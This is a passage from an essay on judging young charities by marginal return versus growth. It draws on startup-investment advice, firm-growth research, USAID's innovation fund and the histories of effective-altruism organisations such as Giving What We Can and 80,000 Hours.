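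The Antarctic charity shows how much it can matter to know about funding in advance. Suppose it expects £200,000, builds the basic website and spends the rest on advertising, and then an unexpected £300,000 arrives. It can buy more advertising, which raises £4 per pound spent, or it can build the better website and spend the remaining £200,000 on advertising that raises £6 per pound. Either way the new money raises £1,200,000, or £4 per pound, compared with about £5.50 per pound if the charity had known about it from the start. Promising the £300,000 in advance would have raised another £440,000 at no extra cost to the donor.

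### Thresholds that donors can't see

The philosopher Antonin Broi argues in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that effective altruists assume diminishing returns so routinely that they might overlook projects that achieve little until many people support them. In his example, Alice and Bob each choose between a safe project and an ambitious one. The safe project does 1 unit of good if both choose it and 0.6 if only one does. The ambitious project does 2 units if both choose it and none if only one does. If Alice and Bob each always look for the best use of their own next pound, both will choose the safe project.

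Broi had political and social change in mind, and he did not claim to have shown that such projects exist or that the assumption does much harm in practice. But donors to small organisations can face the same problem. Two donors with £200,000 each might be choosing between two charities like the Antarctic one, on different continents. If each donor funds a different charity, the charities raise £1,520,000 in total. If the donors agree to fund the same one, it can build the better website and raise £1,800,000. *Concave and convex altruism* concludes more generally that when returns rise, a project worth funding at all is often worth funding substantially.

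The usual defence of diminishing returns is that donors don't know where the thresholds are. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017), the Against Malaria Foundation can carry out only so many net distributions in a year, but a donor unsure of the limit should expect the value of extra money to decline smoothly as it becomes more likely that spending has passed the limit. According to the centre's other article, true returns often rise over some range of spending, but *expected* returns generally fall. Broi grants that this could hold for political campaigns too, since nobody knows how much effort it will take to pass a law.

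But it doesn't always hold. If a donor thinks a threshold is probably around £280,000, the expected value of an extra pound rises as spending approaches that figure. Small organisations also often know what their next step costs, because it is a salary or a website, but are less sure whether it will work. Suppose the better website might work no better than the basic one, so advertising still raises only £4 per pound. With a budget of £500,000, the charity should build it only if the chance of raising £6 per pound is above 45%. A funder can get a quote for the website, but has to estimate that chance from what it knows about the product and the people building it.

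## How funders judge growth, market, product and team

Todd gave donors six questions for making estimates of this kind, similar to those investors ask about companies. He tried the first five on Giving What We Can.

| | About a charity | About a company | About Giving What We Can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Does it have a repeatable way of solving an important problem? | Is the product good? | Does it have a repeatable way of persuading people to pledge? |
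| Reach | Could it do this on a much larger scale, creating far more value than it costs? | Can it win customers for less than they are worth? | Could it recruit many more pledgers for less than the value of a pledge? |
| Market | How much good would it do to solve the whole problem? | How big is the market, and how fast is it growing? | What if everyone who might plausibly pledge did so? |
| Competition | Is the problem neglected, and can anyone make progress on it? | Does it have an advantage over rivals, and is the timing right? | How many others promote effective giving, given the size of the problem? |
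| Growth | Is its impact growing quickly, perhaps exponentially? | What is its growth rate? | How fast is the number of people taking the pledge growing? |
| Team | Are they altruistic, smart and determined, with relevant skills and a track record? | Much the same, without the altruism | (Todd gave no example) |

### Product and reach

For more detail, Todd referred readers to Y Combinator's advice, including Altman's *Startup Playbook* (2015). Altman prefers a product that a few people love to one that many people like, because he thinks it is easier to find more users than to make existing users love the product. One sign that users love a product is that they recommend it to friends unprompted. An organisation reaches *product-market fit* when it has something its users clearly want and can offer it repeatedly. Altman also warns founders against counting sign-ups while ignoring how many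 people stay.

The pledge has a mixed record by that standard. On Whitfield's curve, the share of pledgers who record donations halves within five years, a steep fall for a lifetime promise. But the share then levels off, and people who keep giving a tenth of their income every year presumably want to.

A good product may still reach very few people. In *Startup = Growth* (2012), Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham compares a barbershop with software that teaches Tibetan to Hungarians. Nearly everyone needs haircuts, but few will travel far for one. The software could reach most of the people who want it, but hardly anyone wants it. One-to-one career advice, like haircuts, is hard to provide to many people. During its summer at Y Combinator, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on online content instead of coaching because it was easier to scale. A charity may also reach more people by having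 a government or another organisation take over its programme, a route that companies mostly lack.

Giving What We Can's recent figures give a rough answer to the question about reach. According to Klijnstra, who works there, 1,080 people took the lifetime pledge in 2025. The organisation cost its funders $2.3 million that year, so each pledge cost about $2,100 even if you attribute the whole budget to them. It values a pledge at $15,000, so the cost of recruiting someone could rise sevenfold before it exceeded that value. But Todd was asking about recruitment on a much larger scale, and the people who pledged in 2025 were probably easier to find and persuade than the next 100,000 would be.

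### How large the market could be

In 80,000 Hours' companion article on diminishing returns, Todd estimated Giving What We Can's addressable market, the number of people who could plausibly take its pledge. He guessed that pledging was about as ethically demanding as being vegetarian and did at least as much good, so there might one day be as many pledgers as vegetarians. He estimated that about 1% of people in rich countries were vegetarian. The 1,000 pledges so far were 0.01% of the addressable market, which implies a market of about 10 million people. He said his basic point would stand even if he was wrong by a factor of 100.

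It does stand for the argument he was making there. If the market was only 100,000 people, Giving What We Can had reached 1% of it and was still nowhere near saturation. (With about 11,200 pledgers now, it would have reached 11%.)

But a factor of 100 matters a great deal to a donor deciding how much to pay for growth. At $15,000 each, 10 million pledges would be worth $150 billion and 100,000 would be worth $1.5 billion. If the donor thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the whole market, that chance is worth $150 million in the first case and $1.5 million in the second, which is less than Giving What We Can spends in a year. The comparison with vegetarians is weak evidence for choosing between the two, because people also give up meat for health or religion, and a similar sacrifice may not attract similar numbers.

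In *How To Invest In Startups*, Altman says investors should care about how fast a market is growing and how big it will become, and is puzzled that so many care about its present size. In an interview published by Y Combinator (2018), he said the most interesting companies start with an addressable market of nearly zero. He thought the best predictor of a large market later was how much current users use and love the product. The first iPhone had only a few million owners, but they used it every day, whereas many people who bought virtual-reality headsets left them on the shelf. Altman would therefore probably find the number of pledgers who keep giving more informative about Giving What We Can than the number of vegetarians.

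One of the four questions in Altman's *2017 YC Annual Letter* is whether a company will be easy to copy, because the most successful companies he had worked with all had some advantage that rivals couldn't easily match. If someone copies a charity, though, more people may get help. Giving What We Can has partner organisations that recruit pledgers for it, which a company wouldn't normally want from its competitors. Todd therefore asked how neglected the problem was instead. A crowded field can still be a warning, because a problem that many people have failed to solve may be harder than it looks.

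### Why Y Combinator watches the growth rate

Graham thinks the company's growth rate is the one number a founder should always know. He considers 5–7% a week good during Y Combinator and 10% exceptional. He thinks a company that manages only 1% probably hasn't worked out what it is doing.

Small differences between these weekly rates compound into large differences in revenue. In Graham's example, a company that makes $1,000 a month and grows by 1% a week will make $7,900 a month four years later, less than a good programmer's salary in Silicon Valley. If it grows by 5% a week instead, it will make $25 million a month.

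Graham also thinks founders should use the growth rate to make decisions. They pick a weekly target and judge every choice, such as whether to hire a programmer or go to a conference, by whether it will help them hit it. If the product isn't growing, they have to change it, and they may end up with a different and better company than they had planned. He prefers to measure growth by revenue, or by active users if the company isn't charging yet, because he assumes revenue will later be proportional to them.

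Organisations can easily quote the wrong growth rate. Graham says founders sometimes tell him that they get about a hundred new customers a month, which isn't a rate. If the number stays at a hundred, the company's growth rate is falling, because a hundred is a shrinking share of its customers. Giving What We Can aims for 40% growth in 2026, and Klijnstra clarified that this meant about 1,500 *new* pledges, 40% more than in 2025. The total number of pledgers passed 10,000 in August 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025), so 1,500 more would increase it by about 15%. The 40% measures how much more the organisation hopes to achieve this year than last. The 15% is closer to what Graham means by growth rate, although he would count only the pledgers who are still giving.

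The growth rate is little use for judging the youngest organisations. Todd warned donors not to use it before product-market fit, and Graham expects even successful companies to start with a period of little or no growth. Fast early growth can also mislead. Resolute Ventures' *Seeing Different Problems*, an investor's reply to Graham, points out that a company can grow very fast at first by satisfying a very small market. A meta-charity could easily grow this way if its first few thousand supporters come from a community that already agrees with it.

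### Judging the team

Altman values determination and resourcefulness in founders above experience. In *How To Invest In Startups*, he recommends meeting a founder three times in three months and paying attention if they have noticeably improved each time. He also asks himself whether he would work for them, and says he has almost never made money from founders who were slow to answer important emails.

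All this comes from one very successful investor's memory, without figures. Altman himself wrote in 2017 that founders were often the hardest thing to judge, because he had to predict what someone would be like in five years. A strong team may also not be enough. Altman reports that Y Combinator once funded several promising teams that had no idea what to build, hoping they would think of something, and all of them failed.

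Todd wanted a charity's team to be altruistic as well. Investors have less need to check this because, as Graham points out, a startup's founders can't get rich without also enriching its shareholders. A charity has no shares, so donors depend more on the founders sharing their values. A donor assessing Giving What We Can in 2015 could at least have looked at how fast its five staff had increased the membership.

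### Why a few successes matter so much

In *Black Swan Farming* (2012), Graham estimated that all the companies Y Combinator had funded were together worth around $10 billion, with Dropbox and Airbnb accounting for about three-quarters of that. He thought that, financially, probably no more than one company in each batch would matter and the rest were a cost of doing business.

Compounding helps explain why outcomes are so unequal. In Graham's earlier example, one company grew five times as fast as the other and after four years was about 3,000 times as large. Few companies keep growing at 5% a week for that long, but those that do become far larger than the rest. Statisticians call this kind of distribution fat-tailed because extreme results are much more common than they would be on a bell curve.

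Suppose a fund gives $100,000 each to 100 young charities. Eighty achieve nothing, nineteen return 5 to 1, and one returns 1,000 to 1. Together they turn $10 million into $109.5 million, a return of about 11 to 1. Without the one huge success, the return would be slightly below 1 to 1. The fund should therefore care much less about whether a charity will do fairly well than about whether it might be a huge success. Graham says the chance of a huge success is not a fixed fraction of the chance of any success. He would sometimes rather back 19-year-olds who aren't sure what they want to work on than a safer team.

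Investors disagree about how much the smaller successes matter. Fortune's *For startups, there's more than just hits and misses* (2010) agrees that returns follow a power law, but says many companies end up between total failure and a success on Google's scale, and that an investor can do very well from those. By 2017, more than 50 of the 1,470 companies Y Combinator had funded were worth over $100 million each, but Altman still thought the small successes didn't matter much.

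Y Combinator has taken the same attitude to nonprofits. *An overview of Y Combinator's non-profit program* contrasts Y Combinator with GiveWell, which at the time researched charities thoroughly and recommended the few it thought best. Y Combinator instead tried a range of projects to see what worked. Kate Courteau, who ran the nonprofit programme, said an ambitious approach was worth funding even if it had only a small chance of solving a very big problem.

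Todd assumed the impact of new charities was fat-tailed too. GiveWell's rise suggests he may be right, but one example can't show how often this happens. Investors eventually find out which companies were the big ones, but Graham says this takes about two years, and that the one thing Y Combinator can measure precisely before then, how many of its companies raise money, is misleading. Donors to a young charity should be especially careful about judging it by the money it raises, because a growing budget is often the first growth they see, and it shows only that the charity is good at raising money.

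### When the users don't pay

Todd listed four differences between nonprofits and companies in a footnote to 80,000 Hours' article on the growth approach. The most important is that it is much harder to tell whether a nonprofit's work does any good. If people will pay more for a company's product than it costs to make, the company's growth usually means that more people are getting something they value. Altman makes an exception for companies that grow by selling at a loss, as if selling dollar bills for 90 cents. A charity that gives its product away can grow just as fast when the product achieves nothing. Its users may not complain, because few people object to bad service that cost them nothing, as *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* observes.

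One of 80,000 Hours' co-founders, who later took a second nonprofit through Y Combinator, makes the same point in *Why nonprofits should apply to Y Combinator*. The partners knew that companies should measure revenue or the nearest substitute, but they had no expertise in how the number of malaria nets handed out translates into better lives. A charity could easily maximise the number of textbooks or small loans it provided without improving anyone's life. The co-founder was still enthusiastic about the programme. Before the programme, 80,000 Hours' main measure was newsletter subscribers from certain universities. In the following year, the main measure was career changes, adjusted for their likely impact, and it grew twelvefold, or about 5% a week.

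The Giving What We Can pledge is somewhere between a free product and a paid one. Pledgers give up a lot of money, so their number is better evidence than a count of newsletter subscribers. But their money goes to other charities, and some would have given it anyway. The people the money is meant to help have no say in whether the number of pledgers grows.

At an event for its nonprofit founders, Y Combinator (2016) advised new nonprofits to think about growth in much the same way as companies do. A year later, it said it looked for nonprofits with a good team, a solution to a big problem, and evidence that their work was effective, and that Y Combinator's programme could help. It preferred programmes that had already done well in rigorous studies, but would also fund a plausible programme with a credible plan for testing it, such as New Incentives, which was running randomised trials of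 conditional cash payments. It was open to ideas that might take 10 or 20 years to prove, but expected those charities to track early signs of long-term impact.

Its reason was an estimate that at least three-quarters of social programmes have weak effects or none. If that is right, and you can't judge whether a free programme works from its growth, then an untested, fast-growing programme probably does little good. Todd's list has no separate question about whether a programme works. His product question covers this in principle, and his footnote says a nonprofit will need an evaluation or existing evidence, but a donor going through the list quickly could give a charity high marks for everything without asking whether it works.

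The other three differences mostly make speed less important, or harder to achieve:

- **Competition.** Many company markets have room for only one winner, so a slow company may lose everything to a faster one. A charity doesn't have to take users from its rivals.
- **Ways to finish.** A charity can succeed by handing its programme to a government, by turning it into a business, or by solving the problem and closing. It can also switch to a different problem. The growth rate may be the wrong thing to watch in some of these cases.
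- **Two markets.** A charity has to satisfy the people it serves and also the people who pay for it. Some companies have two groups of users as well, such as Airbnb with its hosts and guests, but nearly all charities do.

When a company grows, its new customers usually bring in more money, but a charity that helps more people may just have bigger bills. Sempere (2026) writes in *Grow vs stay small for startup nonprofits* that founders have to chase funding and are sometimes advised to spend around half their time on it. If they all ask the same few donors, one charity's growth may leave less money for the others. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2015 that Y Combinator tried to avoid this by choosing nonprofits that could show a sustainable funding model.

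Todd concluded that nonprofits will generally grow more slowly than companies. He did not say what a good rate for a nonprofit would be.

### Ten years of growth, with numbers

An invented example shows how much an organisation must grow to make up for a poor start. Steady raises $8 for effective charities for every dollar it spends, every year. Riser spends $100,000 in its first year and raises $100,000. Each year after that, its budget grows by 50% and the amount it raises doubles.

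| Year | Riser's budget | Raised for charities | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1.0 |
| 5 | $506,000 | $1.6 million | 3.2 |
| 8 | $1.7 million | $12.8 million | 7.5 |
| 9 | $2.6 million | $25.6 million | 10.0 |
| 10 | $3.8 million | $51.2 million | 13.3 |
| All ten years | $11.3 million | $102.3 million | 9.0 |

A donor who looked only at the past year would prefer Steady until Riser's ninth year. Over the whole decade, however, Riser raises more than the $90.7 million that Steady would have raised with the same $11.3 million.

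Riser wins because its return improves, not because it gets bigger. If the amount it raised had grown by only 50% a year, like its budget, Riser would still have been 38 times as large in year ten as in year one. But over the ten years it would have spent $11.3 million to raise $11.3 million, a return of 1, the same as in its first year. Its growth would have produced no net gain, and each dollar given to Riser instead of Steady would have left charities $7 worse off. Growth at an unchanged return is worth funding only if that return is already high. Steady's growth, for example, would be worth funding if it found a way to use more money equally well.

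Riser's growth might also stop. Suppose that after year five its budget and results stay where they are. Over ten years it then spends $3.85 million and raises $11.1 million, a return of 2.9. Steady would have raised $30.8 million with the same money. The donor therefore gains $11.6 million by choosing Riser if it keeps growing, and loses $19.7 million if it stops. The two choices are equally good if the chance of continued growth is about 63%. (Averaging the two returns, 9.0 and 2.9, would suggest 83%. That is too high because it ignores how much more money Riser puts to use when it succeeds.)

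The 63% depends heavily on how many years the donor counts. Half of what Riser raises in the decade arrives in year ten. Over nine years its return is only 6.8, and Steady is the better choice even if Riser is certain to keep growing. Over twelve years, Riser needs only an 11% chance of the good case, assuming growth in that case continues throughout. Todd's advice to think about an organisation's size in ten years is sensible, but an enthusiastic donor can justify funding almost any young charity by adding a couple of years to the forecast.

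A donor can also limit the loss by moving the money to Steady if Riser stops growing. If growth stops after year five and the donor does so immediately, the loss is $7.5 million instead of $19.7 million, and Riser needs only a 39% chance of continued growth. But the two versions of Riser have identical accounts for the first five years, so the donor has to estimate that chance without knowing which version they are funding.

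## Whether early growth predicted later impact

After five years, a donor choosing between Steady and Riser has to guess whether Riser's growth will last. Economists have studied this question in companies, where sales and staff numbers are easy to compare from year to year.

### How long companies keep growing

Every limited company in Sweden must file an annual report, so researchers can follow new companies there from their first year, including the many that soon close. In *Bursting into life*, Coad, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2018) used these reports to check whether companies that grew in one year tended to grow in the next. They measured growth by sales and left out companies that had merged with or bought another.

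Among companies two to four years old, growth tended to continue, but only slightly. A young company that had just doubled its sales would grow an estimated 3 percentage points faster the next year than one whose sales had stayed flat. The median young company was growing by about 9% a year, so 3 extra points are a useful gain, but far less than a second doubling. The effect disappeared at around age five. Among companies 10 to 39 years old, faster growth in one year tended to be followed by slightly slower growth in the next.

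Coad and colleagues suggest that new companies grow quickly to reach an efficient size and then lose momentum. They also note that some companies shrink for two years in a row just before they close. If enough young companies do this, one year's result will help to predict the next even if none of the growing companies has any momentum.

A donor hoping for a huge success will care more about the very fastest growers. Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015), in *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, studied such companies in Sweden between 1997 and 2008 and found that they were very unlikely to repeat their performance. Erhardt (2017), in *Who persistently creates jobs?*, gives figures from a related Swedish study. Of the 1% of companies whose staff had grown by the largest percentage over three years, only 1.49% were in the top 1% again over the next three, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

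Ranking companies by the number of staff they added gives a very different result. Of the top 1% on that measure, 31.67% were in the top 1% again. Most of the difference probably comes from company size. A company that grows from one employee to six has grown by 500%, while one that grows from 1,000 to 1,100 has grown by only 10%, but the second has hired twenty times as many people and could easily do so again. Erhardt found a similar contrast among private companies in Bulgaria. Those that had added the most staff had the best prospects for creating more jobs, while those with the highest percentage growth tended to do worse afterwards than other companies.

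Results from other countries are mixed. In the United States and New Zealand, fast-growing companies that survived usually kept growing moderately, although in New Zealand fast-growing companies were up to four times as likely as others to close. In the Netherlands, the larger group of fast growers swung between strong growth and strong decline, while a smaller group kept growing. Todd's argument depends on funders being able to identify companies like those in the smaller group early.

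The evidence better supports his claim that a few big successes matter most. According to Erhardt's review, high-growth companies made up only 3–6% of all companies in ten OECD countries between 2002 and 2005, but created 25–64% of the new jobs. However, a company's growth rate in one period is a poor predictor of whether it will be among the high-growth companies in the next.

### What carries over to charities

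Most of these companies were never trying to become very large. A plumber who hires two people and then stops may have done what they set out to do. A meta-charity that hopes to recruit a million pledgers, or a startup in Y Combinator, is more likely to keep trying to grow, so the Swedish figures are probably too pessimistic for organisations like these. The growth test also covers market, product and team, whereas these studies mostly examine growth alone.

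The findings about companies still matter for a donor considering Riser. Riser was the better choice over ten years only if its chance of continued growth was above 63%, or above 39% if the donor could leave as soon as growth stopped. Staying in the top 1% of all companies is harder than what Riser has to do, so 1.49% would be much too low as a starting estimate of its chance. But to justify an estimate near 63%, the donor would need more than Riser's first five years of accounts. They would need to know, for example, why its return has been improving and whether that reason will still apply when Riser is ten times larger.

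Coad and colleagues left out mergers because they wanted to measure growth that companies achieved by themselves. The nearest equivalent to a merger for a charity is a single large grant, which can double its staff in a year without making another doubling more likely.

The highest growth rates on funding applications are also often the least informative, because a small charity can achieve them by adding only a few people. A group with 20 pledgers can double by persuading one university society, whereas a group with 10,000 needs another 10,000, as many as Giving What We Can has recruited in its whole history.

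### Forty-one bets on fighting poverty

A better test would follow a whole set of young projects, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and measure the good they did instead of their sales. Development Innovation Ventures provides something fairly close. This programme at USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, funded new ways of helping people in poor countries. In its first years, from 2010 to 2012, it made 43 awards to 41 innovations, ranging from cheap reading glasses to technology for monitoring elections in Afghanistan.

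The economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded the programme, later studied with three colleagues whether the money had been well spent. He reports the main results in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer 2023), where he also discloses his role as the programme's scientific director and his part in developing some of the innovations.

According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, nine of the 41 innovations reached more than a million people, but only five of those nine had good enough evidence for the researchers to estimate the value of their benefits. The benefits of those five totalled $281 million through 2019. The whole programme cost $16 million, including administration and unsuccessful projects, so it produced at least $17 of benefit for each dollar spent.

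Hurford's lottery-ticket objection applies much less to this calculation than to Todd's examples. The researchers also picked the successes with hindsight, but they included the cost of all the failures.

The benefits were very concentrated. The reading glasses produced benefits worth $31.8 million, about twice the programme's cost, and road safety stickers for Kenyan minibuses produced $2.6 million. The other three innovations were water-treatment dispensers, digital monitoring of attendance, and software for community health workers. If the figures for the glasses and stickers are on the same basis as the total, these three produced about $247 million, or almost nine-tenths of it.

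The estimate for the glasses relied heavily on judgement. The programme had invested $430,000, about 5% of the total spent on developing the innovation, so the researchers credited it with 5% of the benefits. In a trial, glasses had raised the productivity of tea pickers by 22%. The researchers assumed half that gain and applied it to 6.8 million pairs of glasses in 43 countries. Halving the effect is a sensible precaution, but it is hard to know whether it is enough, because many of the people wearing the glasses are presumably not tea pickers.

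Dividing the credit by share of investment stops several funders from claiming the same benefit but, as Kremer acknowledges, does not establish what would have happened without the programme. Other funders might have paid for the glasses anyway, in which case the programme's support for them would have made little difference. Even so, the programme would still have roughly covered its costs if it had caused only 6% of the benefits credited to it.

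The estimate has also changed. The researchers first put the return at 5 to 1, then raised it to 17 to 1 after updating their estimates of impact and counting more kinds of benefit. After the government dissolved USAID, the programme's former leaders relaunched it as an independent nonprofit. The DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026) puts the return at $39 per dollar. This is the fund's own figure, from an announcement about money it has raised. The fund describes it on its website as an update that goes beyond the earlier set of projects, so the rise from 17 to 39 doesn't mean that the original 41 projects did better than Kremer thought.

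### What the successful projects had in common

The programme gave grants of up to $100,000 for pilots, up to $1 million for testing, and up to $15 million for expansion. If a longer track record helped to predict success, you would expect the tested projects to do better than the pilots. They did, slightly. About 25% of the testing awards went to projects that reached a million people, compared with 17% of the pilots, but the difference was not statistically significant. (With 18 testing awards and 24 pilots, only a very big difference would have been.)

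The pilots were also much cheaper, at $2.4 million in total compared with $9.6 million for the testing awards. The pilots' innovations reached 19.9 million people and the testing awards' reached 77.3 million, or about eight people per dollar in both cases. One of the successes, the health workers' software, began with a pilot grant, at a stage when a funder who insisted on a long record would have turned it down. According to The DIV Fund, it now helps to deliver services to more than 400 million people.

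That counts against relying on last year's results, but it isn't evidence for relying on growth rates, because a project asking for $100,000 to run its first pilot usually has no growth rate worth measuring. The researchers instead compared other features of the projects that scaled with those of the projects that didn't. According to the Center for Global Development, the successful projects tended to cost little per person and to build on existing evidence. Many had an academic researcher helping to test and improve the design, and many used an existing distribution network, such as a government's, or worked with existing institutions.

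Most of these features concern what Todd calls product and reach. A donor could have checked several of them before the project began to grow. The emphasis on evidence also fits Y Combinator's later preference for nonprofits whose programmes had done well in rigorous studies.

The list is only suggestive, because it rests on nine successes. If you compare nine projects with 32 others on enough features, some will look important by chance. The people who found that involving researchers helps were also researchers, and one of them had worked on some of the projects. They may well be right, since a team that keeps testing its product should end up with a better one, but the finding would be more convincing if the same pattern appeared in a portfolio they weren't involved in.

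Reaching a million people is also a much easier target than helping them. Four of the nine largest projects lacked strong enough evidence to show how much good they had done. Kremer describes another project, an automated phone service for farmers, which 3.1 million people had used and which was gaining 600,000 new callers a year. Farmers used it little, found it fairly unpleasant, and often gave up on it, though a graph of its total users would look excellent. When the team experimented with the design, the share of users who reached the content rose from 52% to 63%. Those experiments may have helped farmers more than another year of new callers would have, but they would barely affect the growth rate.

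### GiveWell and Giving What We Can

The organisations Todd named in 2015 are a worse sample than the 41 innovations, because he chose ones his readers already knew. They are still worth following, since the argument was about them.

GiveWell is his best example, but by 2015 it was an easy choice under either test. The tests give different results for its first couple of years, when it cost more to run than it moved in donations. A donor using the marginal-impact test would have refused to give then, but would have gladly given by 2012, shortly before the partnership with Good Ventures. That donor would have been late, but still in time to help before GiveWell's big success. How much the delay mattered depends on whether GiveWell could have survived those early years without that donor's money, which the ratios don't show.

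Probably no one could have predicted that partnership by extending a graph of money moved. A donor would have had a better reason to give if they had looked at the product and team and concluded that GiveWell's research was unusually good and that very rich people would eventually want it.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, an enormous sum by the standards of 2015. That sum doesn't measure GiveWell's counterfactual impact, which depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. GiveWell's contribution is a small fraction of the $1 billion if Coefficient Giving would have found charities nearly as good by itself, but most of it if the money would have gone to much weaker charities.

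Giving What We Can passed both the marginal-impact and growth tests in 2015. Even by Peter's sceptical count, it raised more than it spent, and its membership had just doubled in a year. A donor who funded it on either basis would probably be fairly satisfied now, since its multiplier for 2025 was 7.

The tests would have led donors to give different amounts. Giving What We Can had about 1,000 pledgers in 2015 and has about 11,200 now, a respectable growth rate of roughly 25% a year. A growth-minded donor who saw membership double in 2014 and expected it to keep doubling every year would have predicted about two million pledgers by now, nearly 200 times the actual number. Annual recruitment was also lower in 2025 than in 2020–2022. The Swedish companies followed the same pattern, in which a burst of early growth was real but did little to predict the next ten years.

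### The year 80,000 Hours missed its target

80,000 Hours also did well on both tests in 2015. Its cost per career change was falling, and its yearly total of impact-adjusted points for career changes rose from 266 in 2014 to 614 in 2015. The total then kept growing for longer than the company research would suggest, reaching 1,084 in 2016 and 2,211 in 2017.

In 2018 the staff aimed for 2,200 points and recorded 1,713, so they missed the target by 487. In its notes on that year's review, 80,000 Hours also reported several other measures, and they moved in different directions:

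| | 2017 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact-adjusted points | 2,211 | 1,713 | −23% |
| Career changes worth about 100 points | 2 | 10 | +400% |
| Career changes worth about 10 points | 50 | 38 | −24% |
| Podcast subscribers | 4,000 | 15,000 | +275% |
| Visitors to the website | about 1.6 million | about 1.6 million | roughly none |
| Time spent on the website and podcast | | | +60% |

A donor asking Todd's fifth question, whether the project's impact was growing quickly, could have answered yes or no depending on which row of the table they used. The points are supposed to settle this because they measure impact most directly, but their drop from 2017 to 2018 was largely due to one person, whose career change had counted for 1,000 points in 2017. Without that person, the total would have risen. The staff had put the chance of another change of that size in 2018 at only 25–50%.

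The size of the miss depended on the scoring as well. The staff thought their scale undervalued the best changes, and when they used weights they considered more accurate, they had missed the target by 62 points instead of 487. (The fall from 2017 became steeper, at 33%, because the new weights also made the 1,000-point change count for more.)

Some of the fall came from changes in how the staff measured impact. They had removed several prominent survey requests, which took up readers' time and mostly found minor career changes. The number of people completing an impact survey fell from 6,680 in 2017 to 3,909 in 2018. The staff had probably also become stricter about what counted as a 10-point change. These decisions seem reasonable, but they made the organisation look as if it was shrinking.

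The results also came long after the work. People typically reported a change of plans about a year after joining the newsletter, and it took another two years on average before the staff rated the change at 100 points. The staff therefore credited most of the ten big changes of 2018 to work done in earlier years. They estimated that they would have recorded about 1,100 of that year's 1,713 points even if they had cut the organisation down to one person doing the easiest tasks. At least in the short run, then, only about 600 points depended on keeping the rest of the organisation going. A growth rate calculated from the yearly totals mixes the effects of the current year's work with those of work done two or three years earlier, so a donor could easily reward a team for growth that its predecessors had produced.

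Growth in readers was a worse guide to the most valuable results than it had seemed during the summer at Y Combinator, when the team tracked reading time every week. In 2017 and 2018, the staff asked 13 people who had made changes worth 100 points or more what had mattered most. Five said one-on-one advice, four said talking to someone in the community, and two said reading the website. Reading was the most common answer among people with 10-point changes, and it also brought people to the advisers and prepared them for the conversation. But doubling the number of readers might not have doubled the number of big career changes unless the advisers could see twice as many people. They couldn't do that in 2018, when they closed applications for most of the year and more than 3,800 people joined the waiting list.

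Todd told donors to ask whether an organisation had a repeatable way of solving an important problem. Three years later, his own staff listed this among the things they found hard to know about their own organisation. By the end of 2017 they had recorded only ten 100-point changes in total. They recorded ten more in 2018, which made them significantly more confident that their approach was repeatable, though they admitted that a handful of examples was not strong evidence.

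The organisation has since advised many more people. Its 2018 analysis covered about 760 people advised between 2014 and 2018, excluding the first half of 2017. By early 2026 it had advised more than 7,500. A donor who lost interest after the missed target would have missed most of that growth. But the 2018 figures show that the number of people advised can be only loosely related to the career changes that matter most.

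### Two projects that looked too narrow

Donors using the two tests would have disagreed most about Charity Science and Raising for Effective Giving. In his 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd called them great projects, but thought their founders had been motivated largely by the chance to quickly show a provably high return or do something immediately useful for the community. He worried that nobody was considering whole areas where the long-run impact could be higher. Donors using the marginal-impact test would have liked both organisations if their ratios were as good as intended, while those using the growth test would have marked them down for their limited ambitions.

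Charity Science later led to Charity Entrepreneurship, a project for starting new charities that is now called Ambitious Impact. A donor who had turned down Charity Science because fundraising looked like a small market would have judged the project correctly but missed what came out of it. Todd's market question covers the value of solving the problem the organisation is working on *now*, so it doesn't help much if the team is about to change problems. The donor might have noticed the potential by considering his question about the team. Todd also listed switching problems as one way a nonprofit can succeed, so the growth test can account for a case like this, but only if the donor gives the team more weight than the plan.

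Charity Science is interesting mainly because it led to a new organisation. Most small projects don't, so its case is limited evidence about the others.

### The organisations nobody remembers

Survivorship bias affects all these histories, because Todd could only name organisations that had lasted long enough to be known by 2015. About half of new companies close within three years. If ten other meta-charities had doubled in size in 2014 and then closed, early growth would look like a much weaker sign of later impact, but a discussion of GiveWell and Giving What We Can would not include them. Other groups may also have had excellent early ratios and never achieved anything else.

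A fair test would take every meta-charity that asked for money in a given year, record its growth and its return at the time, and check them all again a decade later. Kremer and colleagues could do something similar because USAID had a complete list of its grants. Coefficient Giving's list of the roughly 40 organisations that applied to its 2025 open call would be even better, because it includes the ones that were turned down. If some of the rejected applicants do just as well without the money, that would also help show how much difference the grants made.

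## How each test changes what organisations do

Charities know how their funders will judge them, and they plan accordingly. If donors check the multiplier or the growth rate every year, staff have a reason to adjust budgets, projects and hiring until that figure looks good. These changes can improve the figure without making the charity better, though sometimes they do both.

### A ratio that may not fall

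Suppose a fundraising charity spends $400,000 in a year and moves $3.2 million to effective charities, a ratio of 8 to 1. Its staff want to spend another $200,000 next year on giving talks at large companies. They expect the talks to raise nothing that year and $2 million over the following three years. That is a return of 10 to 1, better than the charity's average. But next year the charity would spend $600,000 and still move only $3.2 million, so its ratio would drop to 5.3 to 1.

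If donors insist on 8 to 1, the charity can't spend more than an eighth of what it moves in the same year. To spend $600,000, it would have to move $4.8 million that year. Todd made this argument in his 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, when Giving What We Can was reporting $8 per dollar. He thought Giving What We Can should probably spend much more than an eighth. But an investment that took longer than a year to pay off would lower that year's ratio and might drive donors away.

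The limit also rules out spending that pays off quickly but less well than average. If the $200,000 raised $1 million in the same year, other charities would be $800,000 better off after costs, yet the ratio would fall to 7. A donor who never wants the ratio to fall is in effect requiring new spending to match last year's average. That is a very high bar compared with the one Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set in 2025, when it required fundraising organisations to return at least 2 to 1, and somewhat more if they were well established.

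A charity can ease the limit by counting pledges when people sign them, as in one of Whitfield's two methods. It then doesn't have to wait for the donations, though it still has to wait for people to pledge after a talk.

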